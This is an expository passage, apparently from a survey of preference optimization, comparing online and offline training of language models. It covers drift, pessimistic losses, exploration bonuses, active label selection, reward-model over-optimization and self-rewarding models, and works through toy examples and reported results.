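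On general chat, on-policy DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Off-policy DPO reached 41.3% after three passes through its data. In the distillation experiments, by contrast, frozen student text usually worked better than fresh text. The difference may arise because a preference label compares only two responses, while a teacher gives a probability for every possible next token.

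Fresh samples alone do not limit drift. REBEL, another on-policy method, penalized distance from the previous round's model instead of the original, so drift could add up from round to round. Its win rate fell from 43.8% after three rounds to 42.9% after five. A modified version that also accounted for distance from the original model reached 44.1% after five rounds and was still improving.

### Pessimism instead of sampling

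Pessimism, which means avoiding responses whose quality the data leave uncertain, can also protect an offline learner. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the usual KL penalty is too weak for this purpose. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average of π/π_ref under the policy. The resulting method, χPO, differs from DPO mainly in replacing log z with z + log z in the loss, where z = π/π_ref.

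The extra z greatly increases the penalty for raising a rare response to a high probability. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty can produce a response up to 485 million times as often as the reference model does. Under χPO's penalty, the limit is roughly 21 times.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. A reference model writes a decent response (reward 0.5) half the time, a poor one (reward 0) 40% of the time, and two rare responses 5% of the time each. One rare response is excellent (reward 1) and the other is worthless, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Ten labelled pairs have a 12% chance of including neither rare response. The learner may then assume that the worthless one is excellent.

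With β = 0.1, this mistake would lead DPO to a policy that writes the worthless response 94% of the time, with an average true reward of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. χPO would make the same mistake about the rewards but write the worthless response only 26% of the time, with an average true reward of 0.36. A larger β would protect DPO from this mistake, but would also stop it from learning much when the rewards were right. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO cannot avoid this trade-off in general.

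Online training with the same mistaken reward model and a KL penalty would not help here, because its best policy would be identical to DPO's. Sampling would show that the policy now wrote the rare response very often, but the reward model would still give it a high score. Huang and colleagues' example therefore shows a weakness in the online guarantee too, since a policy can meet a KL limit and still rely on rewards that the data barely support.

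χPO has a stronger guarantee than DPO. Its result approaches that of any policy the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. This suggests that some of the offline shortfall comes from the loss and not from missing information. The guarantee still requires a limit on the implicit rewards, which is what DPO lacks in Song and colleagues' counterexample.

In practice, χPO has done more to limit drops in win rate than to raise the best win rate. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. In a standard set-up, with β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With β cut to 0.005, DPO's win rate was 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed above 50%. The experiment did not include online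 training, so it can't show how much of the gap between online and offline training χPO would close.

### Staying close and forgetting less

If on-policy training limits drift, it should also preserve more of what a model could already do. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. Some copies were trained with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty, with many different settings for each method. As the reinforcement-learning models improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning achieved similar gains only by losing earlier abilities.

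On-policy training can reward only responses the model already writes, so it tends to shift probability among them. Suppose the task is to name any even digit. The starting model answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Rewarding correct answers could raise "4" to 75% and "2" to 25%, with a KL divergence of 0.22 from the starting model. Fine-tuning on labels that are always "2" would also make every answer correct, but with a KL divergence of 1.61.

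Shenfeld and colleagues used a similar task, in which a small network classified images of digits as odd or even. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. They also found that on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting model whether or not the training penalized wrong answers, so learning from mistakes does not seem to be the reason they stay closer.

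On-policy sampling was not essential, however. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which fully correct set of answers was closest to the starting model's own. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. On-policy training seems to help because it finds solutions close to the starting model, and a developer who already has examples of such solutions can use them offline.

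Fresh data mattered more in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning caused severe forgetting even when the starting model had written the training text. Generating new text at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting, as did training on text saved from a reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning with fresh samples at every step still caused the least forgetting.

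The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) relates these results to the two directions of KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning averages over the training text, so it pulls the model towards that text. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own samples, so it acts on what the model already writes. The same difference lets HyPO detect drift when the DPO loss cannot. But the experiments on forgetting compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, not with DPO, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is in preference training.

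### Objections to drift as the full explanation

Swamy and colleagues accept that offline methods control drift poorly but doubt that this explains the whole gap. Their most direct evidence is that HyPO, which adds the missing KL control to DPO, still does worse than PPO. Some other part of online training must matter too, although PPO differs from HyPO in both its learning algorithm and its separate reward model.

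They also point to SimPO, an offline method that performs well on several benchmarks without a reference model. As Raheja and Pochhi describe it, SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the better response above the worse one by a fixed margin. Its success shows that a method can work without an explicit penalty for drift, but drift may still be harmful, since a low learning rate or a short training run can also keep a policy close to where it started.

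Swamy and colleagues cite work in which online training still outperforms offline training on tasks where staying close to the reference model has little value. Drift control is unlikely to explain that advantage, but better coverage might, because a policy that moves far from its starting point needs data about the responses it now writes even more.

Swamy and colleagues found a gap between their online and offline learners even though both used DPO with the same form of penalty. This is evidence against the idea that online training wins simply because its penalty is stronger. It is weaker evidence against the coverage explanation, because the online learner's pairs came from its own policy, so the penalty applied to text that the policy was likely to write. Tang and colleagues ran a stricter test by training an offline learner on an online learner's data, shuffled.

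## The exploration view: sampling finds better responses

Exploration is about which judgements to collect next, whereas coverage is about how tightly the judgements a developer already has constrain the trained policy. Suppose a dataset compares hundreds of formal replies to customers but contains no jokes. This is a gap in coverage, so the trained policy might start joking because no label discourages it. But customers might like the jokes, and the developer can only find out by writing some and asking customers to judge them.

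According to the exploration view, on-policy training does better because sampling finds responses better than any in the dataset, and feedback then reinforces them. But ordinary on-policy sampling finds such responses only by luck.

### Passive exploration

Online DPO samples from the current policy and does nothing to favour responses whose value is uncertain. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail even with one prompt and two possible responses.

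Suppose the reference model almost always writes the same ordinary response, with a reward of 0, but once in 100,000 attempts writes an excellent one, with a reward of 1. With β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL-regularized objective would write the excellent response 99.98% of the time. But 10,000 pairs sampled while the policy still resembles the reference model have only an 18% chance of including that response. Every pair without it consists of two copies of the ordinary response. The two copies have equal implicit rewards under any policy, so the DPO loss on these pairs stays at 0.693 and its gradient is zero.

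Xie and colleagues show that if the reference model is unhelpful enough, online DPO can stay well short of the best policy until the number of preference pairs exceeds half of exp(1/(8β)). That is about 6 pairs when β is 0.05 but 134,000 when β is 0.01. A weak penalty (a small β) lets the policy move far from the reference model but provides no information about where to move.

Xie and colleagues point out that offline DPO and PPO fail in the same situation. Deliberate search for uncertain responses therefore can't explain why the usual online methods outperform offline training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to make samples more varied, from raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, to tree search. But varied responses are not necessarily the ones whose labels would teach the policy most.

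### A bonus for leaving familiar responses

Xie and colleagues' own method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes one response to a new prompt, and the reference model writes another.
2. A judge labels the better response, and the pair joins those from earlier rounds.
3. Training looks for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, summed over all the pairs so far, plus α · Σ log π(ỹ|x).

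Here ỹ stands for the reference model's responses, and α is a small positive number. The added term, the exploration bonus, falls when the policy gives those responses less probability. So where the labels don't settle which response is better, the policy shifts probability to other text.

In the example, a pair of ordinary responses now changes the policy. The bonus lowers the probability of the ordinary response, so the policy is likely to write the other response next. Labels then show that the other response is excellent, and the policy keeps writing it. If it had been bad, the labels would have moved the policy back toward the ordinary response.

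This is an instance of optimism in the face of uncertainty, the principle of acting as if the best possibility consistent with the data were true. The algebra behind DPO shows why the bonus is optimistic. For the best policy, the equation for the reward rearranges to

β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

and β log Z(x) is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on that prompt. If a policy is the best one, the less probability it gives to an ordinary response, the more valuable the alternatives must be. A policy identical to the reference model implies that nothing beats the ordinary response's reward of 0. A policy that writes the ordinary response only 0.02% of the time implies that a value of 0.42 is attainable. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the bonus favours those that imply the highest attainable value.

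XPO comes with a guarantee. To get within ε of the best policy, it needs a number of labelled pairs proportional to

C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

where |Π| is again the number of policies the learner can choose from. This leaves out smaller factors and one that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. C_cov, the coverability, is the smallest number for which some distribution μ satisfies π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ≤ C_cov for every response and every policy.

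Global coverage uses the same comparison, but with the reference model in place of μ. In the example, a policy that always writes the excellent response does so 100,000 times as often as the reference model. If μ gives each response a probability of one half, no policy writes either one more than twice as often as μ does. XPO doesn't have to find μ or sample from it, so it can succeed with a poor reference model.

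Coverability is also the condition most likely to limit the guarantee for a real language model. If a network could learn to write any given text with certainty, C_cov would equal the number of possible texts, and the guarantee would be no better than trying them all. C_cov is small only if the policies the network can learn overlap heavily. The proof also assumes that the network can learn the best policy, that probability ratios are bounded, and that every round exactly minimises an objective that becomes harder to optimise as β shrinks.

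XPO isn't fully on-policy, because one response in each pair comes from the reference model. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both from the current policy can keep the method from exploring enough, even if the reference model has good coverage.

In the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for three rounds with and without the bonus. The bonus raised its score from 27.3% to 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 24.9% to 27.2% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Repeating a run with a different random seed can change such scores by 3 to 4 points, so the experiment does not establish that the bonus helps.

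### Where the best responses lie

Passive sampling can still improve a policy a lot if partly good responses earn partial credit. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with artificial responses of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The reward was the average of the tokens' known scores, so errors in a reward model could not affect the results. In one version, the reference model rarely produced the highest-scoring tokens. In the other, the highest-scoring tokens were roughly the ones it produced most often.

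The learner repeatedly imitated the best of several samples. With the total amount of data fixed, small batches from recent policies worked better than large batches that became stale during training. Stale data did much more harm when the best tokens were rare under the reference model. Results were similar with a learned reward model on the tasks that rewarded short or average-length responses.

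Fresh samples can reach responses that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose a perfect response has ten tokens, and the reference model picks each one correctly 10% of the time. It would write a perfect response once in ten billion attempts. But the best of ten samples has 2.6 correct tokens on average, so imitating it raises the success rate per token to about 26%, and the next round of samples comes from this improved model. A learner that kept using samples from the reference model would rarely get one with more than four correct tokens.

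The two-response example has no responses of intermediate quality, so the policy can't improve gradually from ordinary to excellent, and fresh samples don't help. On-policy sampling therefore matters most when the best responses are far from the reference model but can be reached through a series of small, rewarded improvements.

### Choosing which responses to label

A developer can also explore by sampling many responses and requesting only the most informative labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has the largest reported savings, using Gemma models with 9 billion parameters. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model with 100 small add-on networks predicts which response in each possible pair a person would choose. The judge then compares the two responses in the pair on which the networks disagree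 most.

If half the networks give a response a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the variance of their predictions is 0.16. If they all give it 50%, the variance is zero because their predictions are identical. For one prompt, which was to classify a comment as positive or negative, the method selected the answers "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison. It rated "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair.

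With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a standard pipeline that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they extrapolate well beyond their data to get that figure. The labels came from a larger model trained on human feedback, not directly from people. The tenfold reduction came only partly from the choice of pairs, because the method also updated the reward model continually and added a small positive constant to every training signal. Performance eventually collapsed without that constant.

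Active selection can reduce the number of labels needed, even without any on-policy text. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used responses from 30 other models and had a large language model judge the selected pairs. Training on the resulting data matched or beat training on the usual datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. The best selection rules favored pairs that might differ greatly in quality, and they outperformed a rule based only on uncertainty. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, arguing that near-ties are the most ambiguous and so the most informative. However, the goals differ. A near-tie may help a reward model locate a boundary, while a clear contrast may give a policy a better example to follow.

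Choosing prompts and response pairs at random sometimes works as well as choosing them actively. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection in online DPO, with the same number of labels and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy was least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate and took about 20 times as long per update. However, it prevented some collapses in a 2-billion-parameter model. Under one judge, that model's general test scores fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection and hardly changed with active selection.

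Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own samples are already informative enough, but they tested only one selection rule, which relied on the policy's implicit reward. Asghari and colleagues used a separate reward model with its own uncertainty estimate, and found that methods without a reward model were not competitive. The conflicting results may therefore reflect how well each method estimates uncertainty more than whether exploration is worthwhile.

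### What the base model could already write

When a program can check answers, exploration should in principle let a model discover solutions that nobody showed it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether this happens in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but their base models solved more when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

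Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Across the two problems, its pass@1 is 15.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern during training, as pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% and pass@256 declined.

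Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. Distillation from a stronger teacher raised the whole pass@k curve, so training on another model's text expanded the range of problems the student could solve, which training on its own samples had not done.

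*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the update is zero. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail every attempt in 99.2% of groups of eight. This is also passive exploration, but a checker scores the attempts instead of a preference judge.

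Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning does create new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) holds that it makes the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, and so builds solutions that were absent from the base model. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the base model gets each right 20% of the time. It will get all five right in 0.03% of attempts, and will have an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 80%, about a third of attempts will succeed.

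Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A base model gives every text some probability, so no solution is strictly beyond it. In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues distinguish making useful behaviour practically reachable from improving behaviour that is already within reach. By that standard, the five-step solution counts as new, even though the base model could already produce each step.

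Cai and colleagues' results from June 2026 suggest that the outcome depends on the model and the training recipe. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, but individual results varied widely. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on the AIME 2025 competition problems, while a Llama model fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500.

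A three-round curriculum raised the average by 9.8 points. Each round sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that their base versions had failed to solve. Because a teacher supplied some of the solutions, this does not show that sampling alone can teach a model to solve problems it previously could not. Yue and colleagues' results do not rule out that possibility, since they studied models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

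### New scores without new preferences

Exploration can help much less when a fixed reward model scores the responses. Tajwar and colleagues classify such training as offline model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner trains against a model fitted to old data.

Sampling is still useful for search, because nobody can score every possible text in advance. It can find responses that the reward model rates above everything in the dataset, and some of them will be better. But it adds no information about people's preferences beyond the original labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) accordingly describes online training as a loop that collects new preferences and updates the reward model.

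Software tests and larger language models do supply new information, even if they stay fixed during training, so exploration may explain part of the wide margins in Guo and colleagues' study. It could explain the gap that Tang and colleagues measured only by finding better responses, not by adding information, because their online learner's judge used no labels that the offline learner lacked.

Asghari and colleagues' experiments come closer to isolating the value of new judgements. Their standard pipeline, which they call offline, already trains the policy on its own samples, but all the labels are for responses from the starting model. In another version, they collected labels for the latest policy's responses after every 25,600 pairs and retrained the reward model and the policy in much the same way. This version had clearly higher win rates for the same number of labels. The new labels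 could have helped by identifying better responses or by correcting scores the policy had learned to exploit, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

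## The reward-model view: stale judges are exploited

The new labels in Asghari and colleagues' experiments may have helped because reward models go out of date. A reward model learns from an earlier model's responses, and it can overrate the different responses that the policy generates after further training.

### Two sources of inflated scores

Selection alone can produce overrated responses, even when the reward model has no bias. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds a random error that varies just as much. Its errors average zero. But if the policy writes 100 responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 on average, and the response's true reward only about 1.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule.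 When rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score brings

Var(reward) / (Var(reward) + Var(error))

points of true reward, which is half a point here.

These errors make the scores too high, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. For true quality to fall as scores rise, something else must go wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any that the reward model trained on.

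For example, suppose a response with an amount of detail z has a true reward of 2z − z², which is highest at z = 1. The starting model's responses are spread evenly between z = 0 and z = 0.5, and the reward model can learn only a straight line. The best line for those responses has a slope of 1.5 and ranks all of them correctly, because more detail is better in that range. A policy trained to maximize the reward model's score will keep adding detail. At z = 2, the score is about 3 but the true reward is 0, the same as for a response with no detail. Correcting the slope would take labels for responses near z = 2, where more detail is worse, because more labels for the starting model's responses would leave it at about 1.5.

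Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same point in general terms. If a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting model's responses usually differs from the one that best fits the current policy's. Even unlimited labels on the starting model's responses would not remove this difference.

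### How far the true reward falls

Measuring over-optimization with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge. They had it label 100,000 pairs, used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against the smaller models. Tang and colleagues later adapted this design.

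The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted it were

Best of n samples: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how strongly over-optimization erodes them. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score under reinforcement learning would reach its peak of 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20, fall to 0.79 at 100, and return to zero at 148. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted new results with up to 60,000.

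Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could move further before quality fell. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

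They found no equally clean law for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by 21%. A law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons.

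The proof assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label without any information about their rewards. That assumption fails when the pairs come from a policy that earlier labels have improved, so the ceiling may not apply to refreshed labels.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that offline training with DPO also has this problem, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths for each method, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

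Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted them well. With weak penalties, models typically did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The decline began before the models had seen any pair twice, so repetition cannot explain it. IPO was less prone to over-optimization than DPO and SLiC, and the largest models (6.9 billion parameters) were less prone than the smallest.

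Like Song and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues trace over-optimization to responses missing from the data. They trained a small network on a single labelled pair in an artificial task, and all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. So in offline training, over-optimization is hard to separate from poor coverage.

### A prediction that usually fails

Exploitation should hurt online training more than offline training. Online training repeatedly scores new responses and moves the model towards the highest-scoring ones, while offline training uses only responses that the judge has labelled. Swamy and colleagues point out that passing the labels through a reward model can also lose information.

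Tang and colleagues found that their smaller preference model agreed with the golden model on about 70–90% of the pairs it was trained on, depending on the task. Its accuracy on pairs that the online policy produced declined as the policy moved away from the original data. They regard this as a partial explanation of why the online policy eventually got worse.

Exploitation cannot explain, though, why the online policy's win rate had first climbed higher than the offline policy's. Part of the answer may be that the stale preference model was still generally more accurate on the online policy's pairs than the offline policy's implicit reward was. But exploitation doesn't explain why the preference model should be more accurate when both were trained on the same labels.

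In some of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, online training did worse than offline DPO. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, online training with PPO won 47.3% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and DPO won 64.8%. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, online training with GRPO won 64.9% and DPO won 70.3%. In a separate test with a smaller model, offline methods did better when there were few labels, and online methods did better when there were many. We would expect this if poorly trained reward models are easier to exploit.

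These were single runs, however. Ackermann and colleagues stopped DPO early because longer training made it worse, but PPO trained on three times as many samples and may have continued past its best performance. With a 1-billion-parameter model and three runs per method, PPO led by 62.9% to 43.7%. The exploitation view is therefore better at explaining why fresh labels beat old ones than why sampling beats a fixed dataset.

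### New labels for new responses

Developers have long updated their reward models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used new human feedback to update its preference models and policies about once a week. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model learns mostly from low-reward responses, so it becomes unreliable once the policy produces better ones. The survey calls repeated labelling effective but expensive and slow.

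Gao and colleagues used their law to predict that if a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β · d · log k. With the invented values above and d = 10, four rounds would raise it from 0.79 to 6.33. This is probably optimistic, because the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. Retraining the reward model also leaves α unchanged, so it does not remove the ordinary selection error that comes from noisy scores.

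Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated preferences. Over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But with some choices of starting policy for each new round, the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

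A related method trains the judge to distinguish a policy's responses from human demonstrations. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when this judge stayed frozen. Refitting the judge to the policy's current responses suppressed the growth.

Updating a reward model carelessly can be worse than not updating it at all. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simple updates during training drove the reward model's accuracy down towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Balancing the updates prevented the collapse.

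### Old labels for new responses

Ackermann and colleagues tried to bring the reward model up to date without collecting any labels or responses. They refit it to the original pairs, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

weight = π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x) / ( π_ref(y⁺|x) · π_ref(y⁻|x) )

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write each response in a pair, that pair counts nine times as much. After every 100,000 training samples, the method refits the reward model and starts measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy.

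With the 1-billion-parameter model, three such stages gave a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%.

The reweighting may contribute little to the improvement. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but moving only the reference point of the KL penalty raised the win rate to 67.5%. That version still used the original reward model, so about two thirds of the gain did not come from correcting stale scores. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep training stable, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007.

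Other methods use information from the current policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations to the reward model so that the reward model's scores can adapt as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) adjusts the reward model during training using groups of responses the current policy just generated.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, provide evidence that a reward model should match the policy it judges. They tested reward models on picking the correct response out of four, then used 17 of them to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with PPO. Reward models with test scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all worked about equally well if they matched the policy. Results were much worse when the reward model was trained from a different starting model than the policy or on different prompts, even if its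 test score was among the highest.

The test predicted results much better when the reward model only had to choose the best of 16 responses from the starting model, with a correlation of 0.87 between test scores and results across 113 reward models. This fits the exploitation view, because choosing among 16 samples keeps the KL divergence below 2, while PPO can move the policy much further. But the most damaging mismatch was in the model used to initialize the reward model, which is separate from whose responses it was trained to judge.

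### A model that judges itself

A judge can also be too close to the policy. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that reward their own answers. In one common method, the model answers a math problem 16 times, and each answer that matches the most frequent one earns a reward of 1.

If each attempt gets a reward of 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise, all the rewards are correct when that answer is right. But suppose that, of 16 attempts, ten give the same wrong answer, four give the right one and two give other wrong answers. The ten get 1 and the four get 0, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. Training then makes the wrong answer even more common. Rewarding each answer by its frequency instead reduces the average error from 0.88 to 0.59, because the common wrong answer gets 0.63 rather than 1 and the right one gets 0.25 rather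 than 0.

Tan and colleagues tested which reward errors matter most by adding mistakes to otherwise correct rewards on arithmetic problems. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Self-rewarding models drifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

Their remedy trains two copies of the model on different problems and pools eight answers from each. The reward relies heavily on the most common answer only when the pool largely agrees, and an answer with a weak majority supplies fewer training examples. They finally merge the copies into one model. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of competition-style mathematics problems.

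| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdict on each answer | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Frequency of the answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Two copies with pooled answers | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Known correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Every trained model in the table learned from new judgements of its own new text, yet one finished with about half its original accuracy. On-policy feedback therefore needs a judge whose errors do not simply follow the policy's own. Pooling the copies' answers reduced this dependence, and Tan and colleagues found that removing the second copy did more damage than removing any other part of the method. But pooling cannot help when both copies make the same mistake. Only training with known answers increased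 the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

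## The view that judging is easier to learn than writing

Training a policy against a reward model usually works better than training it directly on the preference pairs used to fit that reward model, even though the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Swamy and colleagues argue that a typical set of pairs is enough to learn how to judge a response but not how to write one.

### Why both routes should end in the same place

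Swamy and colleagues first prove that under ideal conditions the online route gains nothing. Suppose the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, and every optimization finds the true optimum. The reward model and DPO then minimise the same loss over the same functions. They arrive at the same rewards, apart from constants that have no effect:

r(x, y) = β log( π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

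Online training next looks for the best policy under r, which is π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. Substituting r gives

π_ref(y|x) · π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = π_DPO(y|x)

and Z is 1 because DPO's probabilities already sum to one. The online learner has gone through a reward model only to come back to DPO's policy. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the policies that fit the labels best, but it holds for any number of labels.

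The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, supports the same conclusion. Processing data can lose information about their source but cannot add any. Ten thousand preference labels carry at most 10,000 bits about what people want. If a reward model trained on them judged a million new responses, its judgments would still carry no more than those 10,000 bits. Both learners also start from the same fine-tuned model, so neither has an extra source of knowledge.

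The inequality limits what a learner could find out in principle, but not how easily it can use the information it has. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, where filling in more squares makes the solution easier to find even if the original squares already determined it.

### One loss, two sources of text

To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize forum posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings for online and offline training. The offline learner and the reward model both started from the same fine-tuned model and were trained on the same standard dataset of human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair.

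GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries on 600 prompts. The table shows win rates over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

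Online DPO beat one pass of offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. Adding a round of online DPO to the smaller model also helped more than a second offline pass. Swamy and colleagues had tuned offline DPO extensively. To check that the gap was not an artifact of GPT-4o's judgments, they also compared the methods on the mathematical objective that both optimize, and online training scored better.

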